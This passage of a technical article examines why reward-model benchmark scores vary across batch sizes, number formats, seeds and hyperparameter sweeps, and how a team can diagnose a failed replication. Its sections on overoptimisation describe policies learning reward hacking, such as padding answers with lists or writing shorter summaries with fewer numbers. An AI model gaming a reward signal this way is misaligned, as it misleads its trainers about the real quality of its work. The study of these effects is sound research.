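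Rounding errors should be at least ten times smaller. In float32, Pulipaka and colleagues measured score differences of at most 0.0016, so a margin could change by at most 0.003. Khatri found that changing the batch size typically shifted the hidden states of two 8-billion-weight models by about 1% in bfloat16 and 0.15% in float16. The strong model's scores have an SD of about 3, so a shift of 1% of that SD would change its margins by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The shift along the head's direction could be a few times larger, but the post's scores are in float16, where rounding errors are smaller.

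So a fault may have remained even after the fixes. For all three reward models scored with the correct template, accuracy was lowest at a batch size of 1, the only size that needs no padding. That would happen by chance about 1 time in 36, which isn't strong evidence, but padding may be the cause.

### Is an error of 1 to 3% still unavoidable?

Even the post's results support only the lower end of Lambert's estimate. With the fixes and the correct template, the three reward models' accuracies varied by 0.9 to 1.1 points across batch sizes. They varied by several points only in the runs without the fixes.

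Newer measurements suggest that correct software can do better. Khatri trained 768 probes, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, to detect spam and judge the sentiment of film reviews. A linear probe works much like a reward model's head. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 and tested it at 4, 8 and 16, in up to three number formats.

For probes that read the last token of a fixed text, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons. On average, 0.076% of individual verdicts changed, or 0.14% in comparisons involving bfloat16. When only the batch size changed in float32 calculations, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed, including those from probes that read generated text.

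Reward models are probably more sensitive than these probes, whose tasks were fairly easy. Preference pairs often contain two good answers, and a margin combines the rounding errors of two scores. Suppose a reward model's verdicts in bfloat16 changed ten times as often as the probes' did, or on 1.4% of items. About 26 of the 1,865 items in RewardBench 2 would flip, and the net change would typically be five items, or roughly 0.3 points.

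This estimate is indirect because Khatri tested no reward models, and Pulipaka and colleagues compared reward-model scores but not accuracies. A direct test would score one reward model at different batch sizes and precisions and count the pairs whose verdicts change. The net change in accuracy misses changes that cancel each other. In Khatri's experiments, it understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

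Small errors matter when leaderboard scores are close together. Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table lists 21 leading models, and 16 of the 20 gaps between adjacent models are smaller than one point. An error of 0.3 points could reorder some adjacent models, and an error of 3 points could move a model from eighth place to eighteenth.

### Why generated text varies more

Most research on numerical noise concerns models that write text, and the larger effects it reports don't apply directly to scoring. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with each model always choosing the most likely next token. Across these combinations, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

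Generation amplifies small errors because a rounding difference can change one token, and every later token then depends on the changed text. An ordinary reward model reads a finished answer once, so its errors cannot grow this way. Khatri found that 12.9% of the verdicts from probes reading the twentieth generated token changed between two runs that had generated different text, compared with 0.15% when the text was the same.

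A language-model evaluator that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer is subject to the same amplification, so its accuracy may vary much more between set-ups than that of a reward model with a scalar head.

### Batch-invariant computation

Software can remove the effect of batch size by adding the numbers for each text in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote three operations this way: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different tokens) and normalisation (which rescales the hidden state). According to a summary of the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs of one prompt with the original operations, but only one distinct completion with the new ones.

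LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for the original. That is a serious drawback for a service that generates text all day. But if the same slowdowns applied to scoring, the eight minutes that Malik and colleagues need for a pass over RewardBench 2 would become 11 to 13 minutes. Computing in float32 is another option, though an 8-billion-weight model then needs about 32 GB of memory for its weights alone. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in float32.

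Even with batch-invariant software, results match exactly only when the model, the software and the type of device stay the same, as *DiFR* (2025) notes. The storage format also matters. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared copies of a model stored in bfloat16 and float16. Even when both copies did their calculations in float32, their outputs fell about 12 points short of full agreement, because rounding during conversion had left them with different weights.

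Batch invariance also doesn't correct a wrong template or a missing end token. It would only make the resulting wrong score perfectly repeatable.

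## Equal accuracy, different behaviour in use

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many pairs. If each ranks 70% of pairs correctly, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 60% of them, if their mistakes don't overlap. These disagreements matter once a developer uses the reward models to select answers or train a chatbot.

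### Selecting answers and training a policy

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. A language model, called the policy, writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with an SD of 0.5. The highest of 16 such errors is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean, so the winning score is about 0.9 too high. A second reward model with unrelated errors would rate the same answer as average.

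Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of updates, the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

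where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 answers, and reinforcement learning usually goes much further.

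If training continues long enough, the reward often keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with similar accuracy also agree in use. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models with different seeds, giving 25 per size for each task. The table covers two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. Its last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16.

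| Task and size | Mean accuracy (SD) | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 65.8% (0.3) | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770M | 69.3% (0.7) | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3B | 71.4% (0.8) | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 66.7% (0.7) | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 68.5% (0.4) | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 69.2% (0.6) | 55% | 44% |

The accuracies differ even less than those of the five seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, yet the reward models often chose different answers. A new pretraining seed produces a new base model, so only the column for shared pretraining shows how often reward models disagree when the recipe stays the same. Even there, two 3-billion-weight reward models disagreed on more than 40% of prompts. Larger reward models were more accurate but agreed less often with others from the same pretraining.

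Several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good, so a different pick isn't necessarily a worse one. Scoring one reward model's pick with other reward models shows how much the disagreement matters. When a 3-billion-weight reward model chose from 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining gave that pick 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave it 2.35. The apparent improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by the first group and 76% as large when scored by the second.

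These shares barely change between n = 2 and n = 64. We would expect this if the two reward models' scores have similar spreads and a roughly linear relationship, because the confirmed share then equals the correlation between their scores. If so, about 11% of the variation in scores between answers to one prompt is specific to a single fine-tuning run, and about 24% is specific to one combination of pretraining and fine-tuning.

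Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

Some policies also became worse. In the dialogue task, the team trained policies with 220-million-parameter reward models and graded the policies' outputs with a larger reward model. As the penalty weight fell from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, the average grade fell from 1.43 to 1.03 to −0.35.

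### One small test of validation loss

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a held-out metric could predict which seeds would lead to overoptimisation. Their standard of quality was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they used to label the training pairs for much smaller reward models and then to score the answers those models selected.

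The researchers trained five reward models, each with 44 million weights, on the same data, changing only the seed. Their validation losses differed slightly. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the reward model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

So a lower validation loss did not guarantee better behaviour in use, but five reward models are too few to show that loss and overoptimisation are unrelated. The test was also extreme, because the reward models were tiny and few developers would generate 12,500 answers to pick one.

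### When differences in benchmark score matter

Evidence from larger models suggests that small differences in benchmark score often have little effect. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of the answers it chose was 0.87.

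This correlation covers reward models of very different quality, so it says much less about reward models whose scores are close together. Suppose the 113 scores have an SD of 15 points. If we keep the same trend and the same scatter around it but look only at reward models with an SD of 1.1 points, like the seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.87k}{\sqrt{(0.87k)^2+1-0.87^2}} \approx 0.13, \qquad k=\frac{1.1}{15}.$$

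Runs of the same recipe may scatter less around the trend than unrelated reward models do, which would raise this figure. Still, a one-point lead on the benchmark is probably a poor predictor of which of two seeds will produce the model that selects better answers.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Among reward models compatible with this starting policy, those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, roughly matching a DPO-trained model that averaged 60.3.

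How well the reward model matched the PPO setup mattered more than its score. Results were much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or was trained only on the Skywork data while PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

These results are compatible with those of Eisenstein and colleagues. Policies with the same average over nine tasks can still differ in answer length, formatting and other traits that the tasks do not measure. The averages also come from the best checkpoint across several settings, which hides any decline later in training. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps and keeps the last checkpoint may see larger differences between reward models.

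### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one reason why accuracy predicts PPO results poorly. Unlike accuracy, reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If $z$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the expected reward changes with $z$ at the rate

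$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

At $p=0.5$, a margin of 2 gives a slope of 0.5 and a margin of 0.02 gives 0.005. Both rankings count as correct, but the policy initially learns 100 times more slowly with the smaller margin.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but a reward model can also have large gaps between answers the policy almost never writes and tiny gaps between those it usually writes. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers a particular policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

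Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion weights and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
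|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the true improvement after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers.

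The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's answers ranks them in the same order as reward variance, so the two effects can't be separated using these models. The results are a clearer reason for caution about accuracy on other models' answers, which mostly moves in the opposite direction. Benchmarks measure this kind of accuracy, because their answers come from a fixed set of language models.

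The same team also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Different policies did best with different reward models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in true quality.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may be why Malik and colleagues found a much closer link between accuracy and results with best-of-n than with PPO. Razin and colleagues varied the training data rather than the seed, so their results don't show how much reward variance changes between runs of the same recipe.

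### Combining several runs in an ensemble

A developer who has trained several reward models can combine them into an ensemble. The simplest method averages their scores. More cautious methods take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models.

In an ensemble, one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. This doesn't affect which answer has the highest average score, but if the ensemble takes the minimum score instead, the lower-scoring model would determine it nearly every time. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

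Averaging reduces errors that are specific to one run. If 11% of the variation in scores is specific to a fine-tuning run, averaging five runs cuts this part to about 2%. Averaging five models with different pretrainings gives a larger reduction, from 24% to about 5%. The win rates below fit this pattern. They show how often the answer selected from 64 candidates for summaries, or 32 for dialogue, beat an ordinary answer from the same policy, according to a larger reward model.

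| Task and size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Few teams can afford to pretrain a modern language model five times, so the column for fine-tuning seeds is more realistic. It shows modest gains of 1.4 to 2.6 points, but ensembles can help more in reinforcement learning. On the summarisation task, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, using a single reward model led to an average grade of 1.73. Averaging reward models from five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 2.36, almost the same as the 2.37 from five pretraining seeds.

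Coste and colleagues report larger gains. When they deliberately flipped a quarter of the training labels, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold score in best-of-n selection by up to about 75% over the average single model. A percentage change in such a score depends on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The ensembles' picks won about 58% of comparisons against single models' picks when each reward model had 44 million weights. With 1.3 billion weights, picks made by averaging the ensemble's scores won 72%.

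In PPO, the cautious ensembles avoided overoptimisation with a penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy. Ensembles of four worked about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

To save compute, some teams build an ensemble by training several heads on one frozen language model, as Banerjee and colleagues did. The ensemble members then share hidden states and probably many of the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging several specialised components into one reward model, cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA reward models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

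### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much memory and compute to score an answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single one. If the weights $\phi_i$ of the $M$ runs are close to their average $\bar\phi$, then

$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + \nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot(\phi_i-\bar\phi).$$

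The last term cancels when averaged over all runs, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of the individual scores. The approximation fails if the runs' weights are too far apart, so all runs must start from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues also train the head on its own first and start every run from the result, so random head initialisation no longer adds variation. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout, and some start from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuned model.

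Averaging weights may also reduce memorization. Each run memorizes mislabelled pairs differently, and the paper argues that weight averaging keeps mainly what the runs share. An ordinary ensemble, which averages the models' scores, still reproduces the memorized labels. On summaries unlike the training data, averaging weights was slightly more accurate than averaging scores.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was a large language model prompted the same way as the one that labelled the training pairs, so the comparison would not reveal a bias in that labelling method. Increasing the number of averaged runs from two to six and then ten delayed the eventual collapse in quality.

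### Errors that every run shares

Neither method can remove an error that all the runs make. In the dialogue experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the answers contained lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the summarization task, training with an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer details that could be wrong.

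Penalizing disagreement doesn't help in these cases, because the members agree. They learned from the same preference pairs, and during training a policy can move towards answers so unlike those pairs that every member scores them too highly.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, measures this kind of failure. It gives each answer a range of plausible scores, which in an ensemble comes from the spread between members. A ranking counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, and the paper reports how often confident rankings are wrong. The reward model's size and the model it started from had the greatest effect on performance. The results suggest that most earlier work, which started from general pretrained models, would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. The paper compares the methods'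 accuracy and calibration, but not the policies trained with them.

The choice of judge may help explain why Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could prevent overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they only reduced it. In the first study, the gold reward model both provided the labels and graded the results, so any preference it had for long answers would have counted as true quality. Some labels were deliberately flipped, but at random, so they introduced no consistent bias. The second study used human preferences, which can contain consistent biases, and checked some results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model that also graded results, probably because that model had learned from the same data as the reward models it was evaluating.

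## Why a published score can be hard to match

A developer who has trained several reward models can combine them, but it is simpler to keep the highest-scoring one and publish its score. A second team following the recipe often trains only once, so it compares a typical run with the best of several.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer trains one recipe with ten seeds and publishes the best score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best will be, on average, 1.54 SDs above the recipe's mean. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured an SD of 1.1 points, which would make the gap 1.7 points. A second team that copies the recipe correctly and trains it once will score at the mean on average, 1.7 points below the published score.

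| Runs the developer chose from | Average lead of the best run over the mean | Lead at an SD of 1.1 | Chance that one new run beats the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 SDs | 0.6 points | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 SDs | 1.3 points | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 SDs | 1.7 points | 9% |
| 20 | 1.87 SDs | 2.1 points | 5% |

The last column doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve. If the developer's ten runs and the second team's run all come from the same recipe, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the new run has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring highest. The column in points depends on the SD, which is uncertain. If the true SD is anywhere from 0.7 to 3.2, the best of ten runs would lead by 1.1 to 4.9 points.

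A developer who plans to release one reward model wants the best one, and can honestly publish the best run's score because the released weights do get that score on the benchmark. But a second team that follows the same training recipe will usually get a lower score, because the published one came from the best run rather than a typical one.

### How a sweep adds to the effect

In a hyperparameter sweep, the winning run owes its place partly to its settings and partly to luck. Suppose a developer tries $k$ settings with one run each. Let $\sigma$ be the SD between seeds, $\tau$ the SD of the settings' true averages, and $m_k$ the average lead of the best of $k$ runs, in SDs. If both kinds of variation are normal, luck adds on average

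$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

to the winner's score. For nine settings, $m_9$ is 1.49. With $\sigma=1.1$, luck contributes 1.6 points if the settings make no difference, 1.2 if their averages have an SD of 1.1, and 0.6 if they have an SD of 3. A sweep over settings that hardly matter is therefore the most misleading kind, because it works like nine draws from one recipe, and the paper then presents the winner's settings as the best ones.

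The winner's lead on the benchmark also depends on which data the developer uses to pick it. Picking the best of ten runs by benchmark score gives the full 1.7 points, but it also favours runs that happen to suit those particular prompts, an advantage that disappears on new ones. If the developer instead picks by accuracy on a separate development set, and that accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with the benchmark score across runs of the same recipe, the lead is only half as large, or about 0.8 points.

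Developers may have tuned their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suggest this because scores on the benchmark's two versions were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own. However, the other developers' models also vary more in their data and design, which could weaken the relationship even without such tuning.

### How developers chose the runs they published

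The RewardBench 2 paper states that it lists only the top run for each combination of base model and training data. With about 120 reward models of 8 billion weights and 15 combinations at that size, each listed run beat up to seven others on average.

The selection added 1.9 points to the score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Tulu mix. The listed score is 69.4, while the three one-epoch runs at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ average 67.5. A team that repeated this recipe and got 67.5 would have reproduced it as well as one could expect. For the same base model trained on both datasets, the listed score is 72.8 and the three runs at that rate average 72.1.

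Selection also slightly inflates the scores of the language-model judges on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, once to pick the best of four answers and once to rate each answer separately, and reported the higher score.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* also chose its settings by RewardBench 2 score, but this doesn't seem to have inflated its result for the original UltraFeedback pairs, since the five-seed mean matched it.

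The reported gains for the two new methods exceed their five-seed means. Reporting only the best of several runs could explain the gap for DRTS, but probably not the one for DeltaUCB. The DRTS gap is 1.4 standard deviations (SDs), about what the best of eight runs would average. The DeltaUCB gap is 5.2 SDs, and even the best of a million runs would average only 4.9. After allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from five runs, a new run would still land that high only about once in 220 tries.

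Researchers were already choosing the best of several seeds when they trained one of the first reward models for language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. For each reward model, they tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds, then kept the run that did best on a development set. They tried several seeds because both the data order and the head's initial weights affected the results.

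If the researchers tried every seed with every learning rate, each published reward model was the best of 21 to 70 runs. But they chose the models using 1,913 posts that they left out of the paper's evaluations, so luck on those posts couldn't inflate the published results. A run that was better in general would still keep its advantage.

### A replication with four seeds and one learning rate

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the summarization results with public models and data. They used Pythia models of three sizes, trained everything with four seeds, and reported the mean and standard deviation over all four. They used a single learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ instead of running a sweep.

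The table compares their recipe with the original and with the one in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which also trained reward models on Reddit summaries.

| Reward model | Peak rate | Batch size | Steps | What the developers chose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3B | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 64 | About 1,010 | At least 7 rates, 3 to 10 seeds |
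| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7B | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 64 | About 1,010 | At least 7 rates, 3 to 10 seeds |
| Huang and colleagues, 1B to 6.9B | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 64 | 1,451 | No selection |
| *Parameter Efficient RLHF*, full fine-tuning | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 5,000 | 5 rates, best checkpoint |
| *Parameter Efficient RLHF*, LoRA | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 128 | 5,000 | 5 rates, best checkpoint |

The original and the replication both trained for one epoch, but the replication had 44% more comparisons and so took 44% more steps. The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues list for their final reward models add up to about 64,700, while the public training set that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so the extra comparisons might add 0.6 points.

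Several other details had to match, many of them in how the text was prepared. Huang and colleagues shortened long posts by removing the last paragraph instead of cutting mid-sentence. They put a space before each summary, added an end token after it, and used a different token for padding. Their code finds the end token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the two tokens were the same, the first match would be the end token itself, and the code would read the score one place too early, at the last word or punctuation mark. For one summary in the paper, the score is 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it, and −1.83 at the word before that.

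The formula for the head's initial weights also caused confusion. Stiennon and colleagues say the weights are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, because the original code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The paper and the code agree if the paper gives the variance, as is usual in mathematics, and the code gives the standard deviation. A reader who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would start a head of 4,096 weights at a typical size of 0.0002 instead of 0.016.

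In their replication, Huang and colleagues may also have misread the confidence rating, which runs from 1 to 9 for each comparison. According to the original paper, labellers rated how confident they were that summary A was better than summary B, or the reverse, so 1 and 9 are presumably both confident answers, in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their largest reward models did so well on pairs with what they took to be very low confidence. Accuracy was 79.5% at a rating of 1, fell to about 58% in the middle of the scale, and rose again to 76.5% at 9. A team that kept only ratings of 7 and above to get clean data would throw away half of the clearest pairs.

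Huang and colleagues didn't remove these details one at a time and retrain the reward model, so their list doesn't show how much each one affects the score. They did make one comparison, between padding on the left and on the right, and the 6.9-billion-weight model's average score differed by only 0.0005.

The accuracies improved with size, as in the original. The table also gives results on summaries of news articles, which neither team used for training.

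| Size of replication | Reddit accuracy (SD) | News accuracy (SD) | News accuracy in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% (0.2) | 62.7% (1.3) | 62.4% (1.3B) |
| 2.8B | 66.9% (0.3) | 66.5% (1.0) | – |
| 6.9B | 68.9% (0.4) | 68.6% (0.3) | 66.5% (6.7B) |

On news articles, the smallest replicated model scores within 0.3 points of the original, less than its SD of 1.3, even though its learning rate was a fifth of the original's. The largest scores 2.1 points above the original, seven times its own SD, so seeds are unlikely to explain the difference. The replication used different pretrained models, more pairs and a lower learning rate, and the two teams may have tested on different comparisons. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

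The SDs on Reddit posts are well below the 1.1 points in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, even though Huang and colleagues also repeated the earlier stage of fine-tuning with each seed. The cause is unclear because the two benchmarks score accuracy differently, and Huang and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training while *ActiveUltraFeedback* kept it constant. Within the replication, the SD also depends on the test data, ranging from 0.5 to 3.1 points across separate batches of Reddit comparisons for the smallest reward model. A team that falls short of a published score therefore needs an SD for its own recipe and benchmark to judge the gap.

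The choice of test pairs matters even more. The smallest reward model scored 50.8% on one batch of comparisons and 77.1% on another. The full validation set covers 241 combinations of summary writers, while the training set covers only 47. A team that tested on held-out training pairs instead of the official validation set would be using an easier test, so it could not compare its accuracy with the published figure.

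Reward models with similar accuracies did not always lead to similar policies. Huang and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO. Two of them moved very far from their starting point, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. Someone who repeated the pipeline with one seed might have gotten a policy like these two or like the other two. The seeds also affected policy training, so the reward models may not have caused the difference.

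### Working through a shortfall of 2.5 points

Suppose a paper reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 70.0 on RewardBench 2 after one epoch of training on 80,000 preference pairs, with a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. A second team follows the description and gets 67.5.

A 2.5-point gap alone is weak evidence that a replication was done incorrectly. If the standard deviation across runs is 1.1 points, two runs of the same recipe differ by at least 2.5 points about 11% of the time. If the published score is the best of ten runs, a single correct replication scores at least 2.5 points lower about a quarter of the time.

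The team should start with the checks that need the least compute. Scoring a reward model takes minutes, while retraining it with five seeds takes around 320 GPU-hours, based on the compute that Malik and colleagues report.

The team can download the published weights and score them with its own software. If they score 67.5, the scoring explains the whole gap, and the team should check for a wrong chat template or a different way of averaging the categories. If they score 69.7, the software explains 0.3 points of the gap, and 2.2 remain. If the developer hasn't released any weights, the team can score another public reward model whose result it knows.

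This check doesn't remove the selection effect, since the developer may have released the best of ten runs. It also doesn't prove that the team scored its own reward model correctly, because padding and template settings are often saved with each model and may be wrong in the team's. The team would expose some of these errors by also scoring its own model at a batch size of 1.

If the team has both sets of weights, it can also compare the scores in each category. Ties makes up a sixth of the total, so a 13-point difference there would produce the whole 2.2-point gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found an SD of 7.2 for Ties, and with that SD, two runs would differ by at least 13 points about 20% of the time.

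The team compares its data and total steps with the recipe. The recipe implies 625 steps, but the team's log shows 563 because its software dropped every pair above a length limit, leaving 72,000. At an estimated 1.1 points per doubling of the data, losing a tenth of the pairs should lower the score by only about 0.2 points. But that estimate comes from another dataset, and losing all the longest pairs could do more harm than losing a random tenth, so the team restores the missing pairs.

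The team's peak learning rate matches the paper's, but the paper doesn't give the schedule. The team's run used a linear decline to zero. If the original kept the rate constant, its learning rate summed over all steps would be twice the team's. In the RewardBench 2 sweep, tripling the rate from $1\times10^{-6}$ usually raised scores by between 0.6 and 3.9 points, so the schedule might matter. The team asks the developer and searches the released files for a configuration, but finds nothing.

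The team trains five new reward models on the restored data, each with a different seed. It leaves out the first run, which used fewer pairs. Even with all the pairs, including that run would bias the mean downward, because the team only began investigating after seeing its disappointing score. The new runs score 68.3, 69.4, 67.2, 68.9 and 67.7, with a mean of 68.3 and an SD of 0.89.

The team now locates the published reward model in this distribution, using the 69.7 from its own software so that both sides have the same scoring. The uncertainty has to cover both the spread of a single run and the error in a mean of five:

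$$t=\frac{69.7-68.3}{0.89\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}}\approx1.4.$$

The published reward model scored 1.6 SDs above the mean of the five runs. Based on a t-distribution, one more run of the team's recipe would score at least that high about one time in nine. The best of ten runs would typically score close to that level.

Scoring accounts for 0.3 points of the original 2.5-point gap. Another 0.8 is the difference between the team's first run and the mean of its later runs, which mixes bad luck with the effect of the missing pairs. The remaining 1.4 is the published run's lead over that mean, and luck with some selection is enough to explain it. The team has no good reason to think that its recipe differs from the original in any way that matters. It can't rule out a small difference, because the 95% interval for its mean is 67.2 to 69.4, and it could easily miss a difference in schedule that changed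 the score by one point.

### When a missing detail is more likely than chance

Suppose instead that the five runs had scored 67.0, 67.6, 67.3, 66.9 and 67.7. The mean would be 67.3 and the SD only 0.35, so the released reward model would be 2.4 points, or nearly seven SDs, above the mean. The same formula gives a $t$ of 6.2, and a single new run with the same recipe would score that high about once in 600 tries. Even if the developer had picked the best of twenty runs, the chance of such a score would be under 4%. The developer's recipe probably differs from the one used in the five runs, and the unstated schedule is an obvious candidate.

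Training logs can help a team narrow down the cause of a mismatch before it trains again. Huang and colleagues released the checkpoints and logs for every seed, so another team can check whether its loss curve falls within the range of four known runs. If the curve is outside that range from the first hundred steps, the cause is more likely to be the data, the warmup or the head's initial weights than anything late in the schedule.

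Different hyperparameters could explain almost any failure to match a published score. The RewardBench 2 sweep shows that learning rate alone can move a score by 10 points, so an unstated setting could seem to account for a shortfall that was really caused by a mistake in the data or an exceptionally lucky published run. Because no result would count against this explanation, on its own it gives the next team nothing to act on.

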